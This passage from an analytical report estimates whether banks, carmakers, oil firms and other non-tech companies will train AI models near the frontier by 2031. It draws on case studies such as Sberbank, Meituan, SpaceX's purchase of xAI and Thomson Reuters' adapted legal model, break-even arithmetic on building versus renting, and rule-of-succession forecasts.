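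All three companies began building their teams in 2023 or earlier. DeepSeek and Meituan approached the leaders in less than three years, while Sberbank, after five years of work, released a model about 18 months behind them. Published methods helped the later entrants; Meituan's LongCat-Flash, for example, uses a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Sberbank could read the same papers, so the difference probably lies more in the people and chips each company could get, and sanctions limited Sberbank's access to both.

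### SpaceX and entry by merger

SpaceX gained the ability to train frontier models by acquiring xAI in February 2026. It paid in its own shares, and the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, of which xAI accounted for about $250 billion. Axios observed in *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) that investors would now mainly be buying a space company with an AI business attached.

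An oil company could hardly acquire an AI developer the way xAI was acquired. Elon Musk controlled both buyer and seller, so there was no rival bidder and no board to persuade. xAI's $250 billion price was also equal to about five years of Aramco's capital spending. A struggling developer might be for sale for less, but its new owner would still have to pay for each new generation of models. Drug companies that entered biotechnology late through acquisitions gained products their own sales staff could sell, an advantage an oil company would probably lack.

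### An earlier attempt by carmakers

General Motors and Ford had already tried to own leading AI in the form of self-driving software. The counts exclude their ventures because neither trained a general-purpose model, but the ventures show how long a large manufacturer will keep funding such an effort.

General Motors bought Cruise, a start-up with about 40 employees, in 2016 and expanded it. By 2022 Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. Only Alphabet's Waymo had also done this in the United States, so General Motors had reached parity with Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars.

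Ford promised $1 billion over five years to the self-driving car company Argo AI in 2017, shortly after former Google and Uber engineers had founded it. Volkswagen added $2.6 billion in cash and assets in 2020. Argo shut down in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself, implying that it expected to be able to buy it.

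Both carmakers had a stronger reason to persist than a bank would have with a language model, because self-driving cars threatened their main product. Cruise cost General Motors a little over $1 billion a year on average. The parity programme described earlier would cost $2 billion in its first year and, at 3.5-fold growth, about $7 billion in its second, so its total cost would pass Cruise's early in the third year. The comparison is imperfect because the accident did much to end Cruise, and a language model used in an office is unlikely to cause a similar one. But Ford gave up without an accident, when it was spending money every year on a product that was still years away.

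A company's patience may also depend on whether its founder runs it. MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor newsletter from August 2026, notes that founders run nearly all the developers at the top of the Intelligence Index, while Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which are run by hired managers, are absent. Founders with voting control can spend heavily on something that may never pay off. Meituan, DeepSeek and SpaceX fit this pattern, and General Motors fits the reverse. The sample is small, and nobody lists the founders who spent heavily and failed. Still, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are rich and technically able, so their absence suggests that an ordinary retailer would need more than money to reach the top.

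### The record and the counts

An asterisk marks a judgement. Compute figures are in FLOP and come from the rule of thumb unless the text gives another source. The distance is the model's lag behind the leaders when it came out.

| Firm and main business | Began | Model | Training compute | Distance from the best | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, financial data | 2022* | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | $1.7$–$2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | Nearly 3 years* | No product uses it |
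| China Telecom, telecoms | 2023* | TeleChat2-115B, September 2024 | $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ | Probably over a year* | Weights released |
| LG, electronics and chemicals | 2020 | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025 | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ | Under a year on LG's own tests | Larger successor followed |
| Sberbank, banking | 2020* | GigaChat 3 Ultra, November 2025 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | About 18 months* | Weights released |
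| SK Telecom, telecoms | By 2020 | A.X K1, January 2026 | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ | Under a year on its own tests | Part of a national programme |
| Saudi Aramco, oil | Unknown | Metabrain, March 2024 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, doubtful | Unknown | 70-billion-weight version in use in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, from a hedge fund (borderline) | 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | About 7 months* | Still releasing models |
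| Ant Group, payments (borderline) | 2023* | Ling-1T, October 2025 | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | Unclear | Weights released |
| Meituan, delivery (borderline) | 2023 | LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$* | About 5 months* | Earlier versions run its app's assistants |
| SpaceX, rockets and satellites (borderline) | 2026, by merger | Grok-3, February 2025, before the merger | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | At or near the best* | xAI is now part of SpaceX |

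Reproduction here means roughly the level of GPT-3, which all five confirmed firms reached or, in Bloomberg's case, narrowly missed.

| Count | Best estimate | If every disputed case counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction by non-tech firms | 5 | 6, with Aramco |
| Parity by non-tech firms | 0 | 2, LG and SK Telecom |
| Parity, borderline firms included | 2, DeepSeek and Meituan | 6, with LG, SK Telecom, Ant Group and SpaceX |

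Excluding the telephone companies would lower the best estimate for reproduction to three but would not change the best estimate for parity. The parity estimate depends entirely on whether a hedge fund's offshoot and a delivery platform count as technology firms.

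## Why most companies adapt or rent a model

A large company that wants AI for its contracts, customer calls or software can pay a developer for each request, download and run an open-weight model, adapt such a model with its own data, or train one from scratch. Many could afford a first year of training from scratch, but very few have tried. The most likely reason is that a company's own model has to offer something the company could not get more cheaply from someone else's model.

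### When building pays

Suppose a company needs $q$ units of work a year, where one unit is a million tokens read or written. Bought access costs $p$ per unit. The company's own model costs $F$ a year in training, staff and upkeep, however little anyone uses it, plus $v$ per unit to run. Let $d$ be the cost per unit of any shortfall in quality, such as the time employees spend correcting extra mistakes. If the company's own model does the job better than the bought one, $d$ is negative. Building is cheaper when

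$$F + vq + dq < pq$$

which means that the yearly amount of work has to exceed

$$q^* = \frac{F}{p - v - d}$$

If $v + d$ is as high as $p$, no amount of work is enough.

Suppose bought access costs $5 per million tokens and one chip can process 5 million tokens an hour. A chip-hour costs about $5, roughly what Thomson Reuters' reported costs imply for Nvidia's B200 in 2026. A company that runs its own model then pays $1 per million tokens if its chips are always busy, $2 if they are busy half the time, and $5 if they are busy a fifth of the time. In the last case, running the model costs as much as bought access, even before the cost of training. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, said in Artificial Lawyer's *TR CEO Steve Hasker on Thomson 1.0* (2026) that he expects a significant cost advantage if the company can get its chips anywhere near full use.

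The table assumes a running cost of $2. Its fixed costs are Thomson Reuters' average spending and the costs given earlier for the two from-scratch programmes, which include computing but not staff.

| Programme | Fixed cost a year | Bill for bought access at which building breaks even | The same, if lower quality costs $1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | $20 million | $33 million | $50 million |
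| Training from scratch on a hundredth of a leader's research computing | $200 million | $333 million | $500 million |
| Training from scratch on a tenth | $2 billion | $3.3 billion | $5 billion |

The $3.3 billion is about a fifth of JPMorgan Chase's entire technology budget in 2024.

Small differences in quality can outweigh these savings. An employee who costs $60 an hour costs $1 a minute, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or several long novels. If staff need three extra minutes to handle that much text because the company's own model is worse, the added labor cancels the $3 saved per million tokens. Price matters most for bulk work that nobody checks line by line.

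Training from scratch also looks better than it should when compared only with bought access. The company could instead download an open-weight model and run it on the same chips for about the same $2, with almost no fixed cost. Training from scratch would then save nothing on running costs, so it is worthwhile only if the new model is better at the company's work or gives the company some control that a downloaded model can't. The new model is unlikely to be better, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, while a company with a hundredth of the leaders' budget would trail by about two years.

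Prices also change. If the price of renting an equally good model fell to $2.50 while the company's own running cost stayed at $2, the company would need to process 40 trillion tokens a year to break even on adaptation, up from 6.7 trillion. It could cut its running cost by switching to a newer base model, but it would then have to repeat the adaptation.

### How Thomson Reuters made its model

The best-documented adapted model is Thomson, which Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. The company owns the Reuters news agency, but its technology chief, Joel Hron, says in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026) that it mainly sells software for law, tax and compliance, and that news is less than 10% of the business. By the revenue test, the company is therefore closer to a technology firm than to a bank or a carmaker.

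In August 2024 Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign, a start-up in Cambridge, England, where former Google DeepMind scientists were building a legal model. Thomson Reuters had also tried light fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). Avoiding this "forgetting" became the main technical problem.

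The team started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. It first worked with Imperial College London to change how the model answered politically contested questions. It then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, split roughly equally among company documents, synthetic text made from those documents, and general material such as mathematics and code to preserve the model's existing skills. The team had discarded more than 98% of the available text. Finally, it trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward sound research and accurate citations when the model used the company's own search tools.

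The technical report, *Thomson*, describes a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists who never had more than 368 chips. The work took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5. The final run cost under $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent over two years on staff, computing, experts and suppliers. Hasker says this excludes the price of Safe Sign. The company already owned the legal texts and, by Lorica's account, employed more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. A retailer that budgeted $40 million for a similar project would therefore leave out much of what made this one possible.

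The training was probably smaller than its reported $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. More than half of that total comes from continued pre-training, for which *Thomson* assumes that the chips ran at 85% of their peak speed, far above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu consider normal. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, so the rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \times (200 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.0 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

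for that stage, about a twelfth of the reported figure.

### What its tests show

The company compared Thomson with its base model and with rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5, the base | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks carried out with tools (Harvey benchmark) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
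| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Average of nearly all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Adaptation clearly improved the model at the work it was meant for and made it slightly worse at other work. The average score is weaker evidence that Thomson is a frontier model, because many of the tests cover legal work, the company wrote some of them, and the comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model at the time.

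Thomson Reuters also asked 35 attorney editors to judge pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Over about 3,000 tasks, they preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in 53% to 62% of comparisons and the rival in 29% to 33%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals could search only the web. Compared with a version of itself without those databases, the full system won on 57% of legal questions and lost on 24%. Much of its lead may therefore come from data that the company could also connect to a rented model. Thomson Reuters (2026) maintains that its training adds something beyond access to content, but this study can't settle that because no rival had the same databases.

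Few outsiders have checked Thomson's results. The testing company Vals AI ran some of the legal and tax benchmarks, and a law professor who tried Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude on corporate tax questions found all three correct but liked Thomson's answers best. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) noted at the launch that independent testers had not yet extensively validated the results.

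### Why it still pays for Claude

Thomson Reuters first used Thomson to extract information from large sets of documents in CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers. CoCounsel as a whole still relies mostly on Claude, Hron said in an interview reported in The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Four days before launching Thomson, the company released a new version of CoCounsel built on Anthropic's software for AI agents, according to Blake's *Thomson Reuters Launches $40M LLM Built on Qwen* (2026).

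By October, Thomson handled 5% to 10% of the computing CoCounsel's models did for users, Hron told Lorica. At the illustrative prices above, the project would break even only if buying that work would cost $33 million a year. Buying all of CoCounsel's model use would then cost $330 million to $670 million a year, which seems too much for one product. The project has probably not yet paid for itself through lower running costs, but it could if the company moves more work to Thomson and its yearly spending falls.

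A company's own model may bring other returns besides cost savings. Balakrishnan (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches its own AI model*, reports that the model may strengthen the company's position in negotiations with suppliers. A buyer that can credibly move a tenth of its work elsewhere may get a better price on the rest. The same article cites a warning from analysts at the bank CIBC that the company's AI investments would also cut into its profit margins.

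### Foxconn and other adapters

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, announced a model called FoxBrain in March 2025. Its research arm, the Hon Hai Research Institute, built FoxBrain on the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 120 Nvidia H100 chips for about four weeks. That is roughly 81,000 chip-hours, or $120,000 to $240,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The final Thomson run took 88,000 chip-hours, but on chips with more than twice the peak speed.

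Foxconn also had help from Nvidia, which gave advice and let the institute use its Taipei-1 supercomputer and training software (Taipei Times, 2025). Foxconn originally designed FoxBrain for internal use (The Korea Times, 2025). The institute said that the model beat Llama-3-Taiwan-70B, another adaptation of the same size, in most categories of a test in traditional Chinese. This shows that Foxconn could adapt a model competently, but it is little evidence of how FoxBrain compared with the best models of early 2025. Foxconn makes phones and servers, so it is not a clear example of a non-technology company.

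Most of the other adapters Lorica describes are plainly technology firms. One, the software company C3 AI, shows when adapting a model beats renting one. Its programming system does not appear in public training data. Models that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, frontier models passed about 60%, but each answer took roughly two minutes. In the break-even rule, private knowledge of this kind can make $d$ negative. A bank with decades-old internal software might have a similar reason to adapt.

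### Training that suppliers sell

Some suppliers let customers take over training partway through. Amazon's Nova Forge, introduced in December 2025 at $100,000 a year, provides saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and manages the training infrastructure. The customer adds its own data and continues training from a checkpoint. Reddit used the service to build a moderation model, and reports that the model missed fewer threats and replaced several older ones. The French developer Mistral also sells a service, called Forge, for training its models further.

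As with other kinds of adaptation, the customer practises choosing data and writing tests but learns little about designing a network or keeping a large training run stable. Ownership depends on the contract. A customer that can use its model only through the supplier's cloud has to accept that supplier's prices, even if it has exclusive use of the model. A customer that holds the weights can move them to other chips. Investors evidently expect demand for models that customers can keep, since The Next Web reports that a start-up called River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026 to let companies train and keep their own.

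### Surveys of building and buying

Surveys suggest that companies mostly buy AI applications rather than build them. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies in late 2025. Companies had bought 76% of their AI applications, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest. "Built" includes applications that a company's own programmers made using a rented model, so the share that involved training a model must be much smaller.

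Few companies seem to have the figures they would need to apply a break-even rule. Blake reports a survey of more than 1,500 professionals by Thomson Reuters' research institute, in which 18% said their organisation tracked its return on AI and 40% did not know whether it did. Many companies probably rent by default, because renting needs no large commitment and is easy to reverse.

### Data, prices and suppliers

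Companies that want more control often want it to protect their data. Hasker says law firms worry about client information leaking to an AI developer or a competitor, and Thomson Reuters is discussing putting copies of Thomson inside its customers' own systems. A hospital or bank with the same worry can run an open-weight model on machines it controls, without having to train anything.

Price is a second motive. Balakrishnan describes companies such as Uber quickly using up their AI budgets. 聯合新聞網's *路透AI模型 結合阿里千問打造* cites Ramp payment data showing that Claude Fable 5 made up a steady 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools in its first two months. The article also relays a report of weak demand from business customers. However, high prices mainly push buyers towards cheaper models, and suppliers can respond by cutting prices, as Google has already done for subscriptions.

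The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also raised the concern that a supplier's best model can become unavailable while customers depend on it. A carmaker can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, or an open-weight model that it has already tested on its own tasks. Either would cost far less than a training programme. Building its own frontier model might not reduce this risk, because a regulator worried about a capability could restrict that model too.

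A company that adapts an open-weight model still depends on the developer for new versions. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and The Next Web reports that the American senator Tom Cotton has warned of backdoors, hidden behaviour that an outsider could trigger. Alibaba has said it wants to charge its biggest users. Hron says his company isn't necessarily tied to Qwen. A downloaded copy would keep working if Alibaba stopped releasing new models, but it would fall further behind each year, and a company that wanted to keep up would need another source.

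These risks do favour training from scratch for a company that can accept neither American nor Chinese suppliers. Sberbank is closer to that position than an American retailer is, because the retailer can choose among several suppliers at home.

### A substitute more often than a step

Adapting a model may well lead a company towards training one from scratch. Thomson Reuters now has people who can prepare training data, run hundreds of chips and carry out reinforcement learning. *Thomson* argues that each new generation can start from the company's own previous model, so after a few rounds its original dependence on someone else's weights hardly matters. SK Telecom released a model built on Qwen in mid-2025 and its large from-scratch model about six months later.

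SK Telecom, however, had already trained smaller models from scratch and was competing in a government programme that required doing so. Other companies that adapt a model successfully tend to adapt again. C3 AI has repeated its process over five generations as stronger open models appeared. Hron expects better open models to give Thomson Reuters stronger foundations too, which suggests the company won't keep building on its own old checkpoints indefinitely. Bloomberg went from training its own model to using other developers' models.

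Most companies adapt or rent a model because training their own would cost far more. Continued pre-training took Thomson Reuters about 36,000 chip-hours, or roughly $190,000. Training a network of the same size from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take a hundred times as long at the same efficiency. The final run would therefore cost about $19 million, not counting experiments, which would cost much more. Thomson Reuters could afford that, but it would be paying to reproduce what it can already download, and it would still have to do the legal training afterwards.

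Hron compares renting a model to renting a house, where the tenant builds no equity. But a model loses value much faster than a house. The data, tests and trained staff a company uses to adapt a model last longer, and it can reuse them on the next open-weight model. They would also let an experienced adapter start training from scratch sooner than other companies if good open weights became unavailable. As long as good open-weight models keep appearing, adaptation is mainly a substitute for training from scratch, because it gives a company most of the benefits of its own model and removes the strongest reason to build one.

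## From the cases to a probability

By late 2026, no company clearly outside the technology sector had demonstrably trained a model within 12 months of the best, though a few had matched the performance of older leading models. Estimating the chance of parity in the next five years from this record requires deciding which firms to count, what to assume before looking at the data, and which older technologies to compare with AI. Defensible choices give estimates from under 10% to over 80%.

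### A rate from AI's own record

Suppose that non-tech firms reach some level of model training at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ firms a year. The chance that no further firm does so in the next $h$ years is then $e^{-\lambda h}$. Nobody knows $\lambda$, so the calculation averages over its possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the record. If $k$ firms have reached the level in $T$ years, the chance of at least one more is

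$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k+a}$$

The result follows from a prior belief about $\lambda$ proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}$. After $k$ events in $T$ years, the belief becomes proportional to $\lambda^{k+a-1}e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda h}$ over this updated belief gives the fraction in brackets raised to the power $k+a$. The prior weight $a$ therefore has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary events to the $k$ real ones.

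Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed this approach in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession. That rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at $(S+1)/(N+2)$ after $S$ successes in $N$ trials, but it is unclear what counts as a trial in a continuous record. In their example, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if each trial is a decade, but 52% if each trial is a year. The newer formula gives 50% whatever the unit of time.

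The recommended value is $a = 1$. The Jeffreys prior, one of the variants in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, corresponds to $a = 0.5$ and assumes less than $a = 1$ does. Setting $a = 0$ would give an event that has never happened no chance of happening, which is absurd when several firms are attempting it.

The table counts $T$ from GPT-3's release in mid-2020, so $T$ is 6.5 years at the end of 2026. The forecast runs to the end of 2031.

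| What counts as an event | $k$ | Chance of another by the end of 2031, $a = 0.5$ | The same, $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity by a non-tech firm, best estimate | 0 | 25% | 43% |
| Parity, if LG's test results qualify | 1 | 58% | 68% |
| Parity, if DeepSeek and Meituan count as non-tech | 2 | 76% | 82% |
| Parity, every disputed case | 6 | 98% | 98% |
| Reproduction of roughly GPT-3's level | 5 | 96% | 97% |

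Reclassifying a single firm changes the probability more than switching between the two priors does. With the lower prior, counting LG as within 12 months of the leaders in July 2025 raises the chance of another such firm from 25% to 58%. Whether LG should be counted depends on whether its own tests were fair.

The formula doesn't include the number of firms that might have tried. If each of $N$ firms has a rate of $r$, the group's rate is $Nr$. Doubling $N$ spreads the same few events over twice as many firms, which halves the estimate of $r$ and leaves $Nr$ unchanged. $N$ matters only if the group grows or shrinks, or if the question concerns one firm. With zero events among 500 large companies, the average company's estimated chance of reaching parity in five years is about 0.08% or 0.15%, depending on the prior.

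Counting from a later date raises the forecast, because a shorter period without an event is weaker evidence. With zero events in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the forecast is 33% or 56%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives too high a probability when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait, as is the case here.

One remedy is to choose a lower starting probability. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Laplace's rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in its very first period, and suggests taking a more sensible figure from comparable cases. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes how this works when every year counts as one trial. With a first-year probability of $p_1$ and one imaginary success, the chance becomes

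$$P = \frac{h}{1/p_1 + T - 1 + h}$$

For the six older technologies that outsiders mastered within 12 years, the first outsider took about six years on average, which implies a chance of roughly 16% a year. That average includes only successes, so 5% to 10% a year is a fairer starting point for a technology whose outcome is unknown. This gives a 16% to 24% chance of parity within five years.

The formula also assumes that the event will eventually happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) describes Haldane's variants of Laplace's rule, which leave some probability that a pattern will never break. If there is a one-in-three chance that no non-tech firm will ever reach parity, the 25% and 43% fall by a third, to 17% and 29%.

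### A rate from older technologies

The end of 2031 is 11.5 years after GPT-3's release. The older cases show how often a firm from another industry reached reproduction or parity in a similar time, rounded up here to 12 years. The table also scores how closely each technology resembles frontier training in the cost of entry, how fast the best level advances and how easy it is to buy a good substitute. A score of 2 means a close resemblance, 1 a partial one and 0 hardly any. All the scores and most of the parity dates are judgements.

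| Ability | Reproduction within 12 years | Parity within 12 years | Cost | Pace | Supply | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a research laboratory | Yes | Perhaps (counts as half) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Building computers | Yes | Yes, by year 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Programming | Yes | Yes, by year 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Genetic engineering of drugs | Yes | Yes, by about year 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
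| Generating electricity | Yes | Yes, by year 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Making chips for own use | Yes | No | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Making leading-edge logic chips | No | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Designing advanced chips | No | No | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Adding the three scores gives some weight to a case that resembles AI in only one respect. Multiplying them is stricter because it excludes any technology that was cheap to enter, however fast it moved. Adding is reasonable if the three obstacles work separately, and multiplying is reasonable if firms give up only when they face all three at once.

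| Share of cases | Equal weights | Sum of scores | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction within 12 years | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Parity within 12 years | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| Parity within 12 years, given none by year 7 | 30% | 18% | 7% |

The last row is the one to compare with the rate formula. By the best estimate, AI has already gone 6.5 years without parity, so the comparison excludes computers, programming and electricity, where outsiders reached parity sooner. Genetic engineering is the only clear success among the five remaining cases.

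Three of the five remaining cases concern chips, so they are hardly independent. Merging them into one case of average weight raises the 18% estimate to 39% and the 7% estimate to 18%. Correcting for the choice of cases would lower the estimates, because laboratories, computers, programming and genetic engineering are in the table because outsiders succeeded at them.

Firms outside the technology sector did reproduce roughly GPT-3's level, which allows a small test of the weights. The summed scores gave this outcome a probability of 56%, and the multiplied scores gave it 29%. The result favours summing, the milder weighting, but a single outcome is weak evidence.

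### Published projections

Projections of the number of large models seem far more favourable to newcomers. Epoch AI counted one notable model above $10^{26}$ FLOP in early 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030 (61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one). GovAI forecast 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028.

Most of these models would be far behind the best. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3's $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, it would reach nearly $10^{30}$ FLOP by early 2030, and a model at the threshold would use roughly a ten-thousandth of that computing. A carmaker that trained such a model would add to the count but still be far from parity.

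The number of models that use at least a tenth of the largest run's computing is more useful for judging parity. Under the lag formula, a developer also needs about a tenth of the leaders' budget to stay 12 months behind them. Epoch AI expects 11 models that meet this computing threshold in 2030, with scenarios of 3 and 56, and GovAI expects 14 to 16 a year until 2028.

Those counts are of models, and one developer can release several. Epoch AI lists 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, from 12 developers. At that ratio, 11 models would come from about four developers. The middle scenario could therefore come true without any new developers. The aggressive one would involve about 20 developers, so it would probably require some new ones.

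Epoch AI tested its method on past data. Its forecasts of the yearly number of new models were off by an average of five at two years ahead and 8.5 at five years ahead. An error of that size is tolerable in a total of 235 but not in a forecast of 11. However, these errors are averages over several thresholds, and Epoch AI did not measure the error for models near the frontier separately.

A threshold can also turn on a detail that developers disclose late or never. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has about 48 billion active weights on average, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, which also gives its training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then yields at least

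$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 0.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Using the 35 trillion tokens that The Decoder reports, the total is $1.0 \times 10^{25}$. Both figures are well below the earlier estimate of $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, which assumed the same share of active weights as an older Meituan model. LongCat-2.0 is therefore roughly at the threshold rather than clearly above it. This uncertainty is likely to grow, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier developers are disclosing less.

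Forecasting sites have asked a related question, but they sort developers by country. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks who will train a model with at least $10^{27}$ FLOP before June 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists the December 2025 consensus as 81% for an American developer and 55% for one from elsewhere. Questions on Metaculus similarly separate Chinese developers from others, or authoritarian countries from the rest. A model from LG or Meituan would count as foreign in such questions, just like one from Alibaba, so the percentages provide almost no evidence about which industries will train these models.

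### What could change the rate

The rate has probably not been constant. DeepSeek and Meituan, the two borderline firms that very probably reached parity, both did so in the last two of the 6.5 years. If the rate were constant, both would fall that late only about 9% of the time. Two firms are too few to establish a trend, but their timing suggests that an average that includes the early years, which had no such cases, may understate the current rate for firms of this kind.

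If the leaders' spending grew more slowly, parity would become more likely, because a firm with a steady budget would stop falling further behind. But if spending slowed because progress was disappointing, a bank's board would be unlikely to enter the field. In Epoch AI's cautious scenario, investment levels off for this reason, and only three models a year come close to the largest run.

AI that automates model development would reduce the need for scarce know-how. By the earlier estimate, a small developer needs about ten times as much computing as OpenAI to get the same result. If better tools cut that to three times as much, its lag would shrink by about half a year. This would clearly make reproduction more likely. The effect on parity is uncertain, because the leading developers would have the best tools first and could use them to pull further ahead.

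An end to open-weight releases would push some companies towards training from scratch, but perhaps fewer than expected. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. That is about 16 trillion tokens a year. Buying all of them at the illustrative price of $5 per million would cost about $82 million, a quarter of the $333 million at which even the smaller from-scratch programme breaks even. Without open models, AT&T would do better to rent, unless prices rose steeply or several companies shared a programme.

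The effect would be stronger where renting is difficult. T-Bank, a Russian competitor of Sberbank, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. According to CNews' *Исследователи ИИ-центра «Т-Банка» разработали новые методы обучения моделей для снижения затрат* (2026), the adapted model serves more than 200 internal services and handles half the traffic on the bank's language-model platform. It costs between a quarter and a little over a third as much per request as a Qwen model seven times its size. T-Bank has little reason to follow Sberbank into training from scratch while Alibaba keeps releasing models this useful. If the releases stopped, T-Bank could still use its existing copy, so the pressure to train its own model would grow over years rather than weeks.

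State sponsorship has raised the rate more than anything else in the record. Without the four state-backed reproductions, $k = 1$, and the chance that another company reproduces GPT-3's level without state backing is 58% to 68%, compared with 96% or more for all non-tech firms. If governments stopped sponsoring companies, the rate would fall sharply. Sponsored companies also enter in groups, because one government programme can back several at once. The formula treats them as independent, so it overstates how much can be inferred from five events.

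Regulation could slow the spread or speed it up. Duties that begin at a compute threshold add testing and legal costs, which are a greater burden for a drug maker with one model than for a developer with many. A limit on how fast the leaders may advance would help followers. If the leaders stood still for a year while a firm 18 months behind advanced at the leaders' former pace, that firm would end the year six months' worth of progress behind.

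Acquisitions could become more common without raising the rate of reproduction or parity as counted here. Isidore, in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, suggests that the merger reflected how much cash xAI needed, and *xAI Blasts Off* expected it to bring more money for AI research. Other developers may run short of money too. Applying the formula to this one purchase gives a 58% to 68% chance of another by the end of 2031, but that is surely too high, because Musk controlled both companies.

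### Forecasts to the end of 2031

The forecasts in the last column are original estimates for this report, based on the arithmetic above and on judgement. They exclude borderline firms and acquisitions. The ranges show how far a reasonable person could move each figure by choosing other cases, weights or classifications.

| Event by the end of 2031 | From the rate formula | From older technologies | Forecast | Range |
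|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction: a non-tech firm trains a model as good as the best of late 2026 | 96–97%, for GPT-3's level only | 29–75% | 85% | 70–95% |
| The same, without state backing | 58–68%, for GPT-3's level only | Not estimated | 45% | 25–65% |
| Parity: a non-tech firm trains a model no more than 12 months behind the best | 25–43% | 7–39% | 25% | 10–45% |
| Parity by a bank, oil company, carmaker, drug maker or retailer | Not estimated | Not estimated | 7% | 2–15% |

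The forecast for reproduction is high mainly because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling. If that cost falls 4.1-fold a year, it will be about 1,200 times lower after five years. Achieving what the leaders get from about $20 billion a year of research computing would then cost about $17 million, or $170 million for a firm that needs ten times as much computing to get the same result. Sberbank came within about 18 months of the leaders while under sanctions, so it or a Korean company should be able to match them with a lag of five years. The forecast is no higher than 85% because a company that can reproduce a level may choose not to. By 2031 anyone will probably be able to download a better model, and companies may give up frontier training, as Bloomberg did.

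The rate formula gives a 25% to 43% chance of parity if nobody outside the sector has reached it. A one-in-four chance that LG or SK Telecom has already reached parity would raise this to between 33% and 50%. The older technologies suggest a lower figure. So does the cost of keeping up, which multiplies every year and which the formula leaves out by assuming a constant rate. A forecast of 25% gives these two considerations somewhat more weight than the formula.

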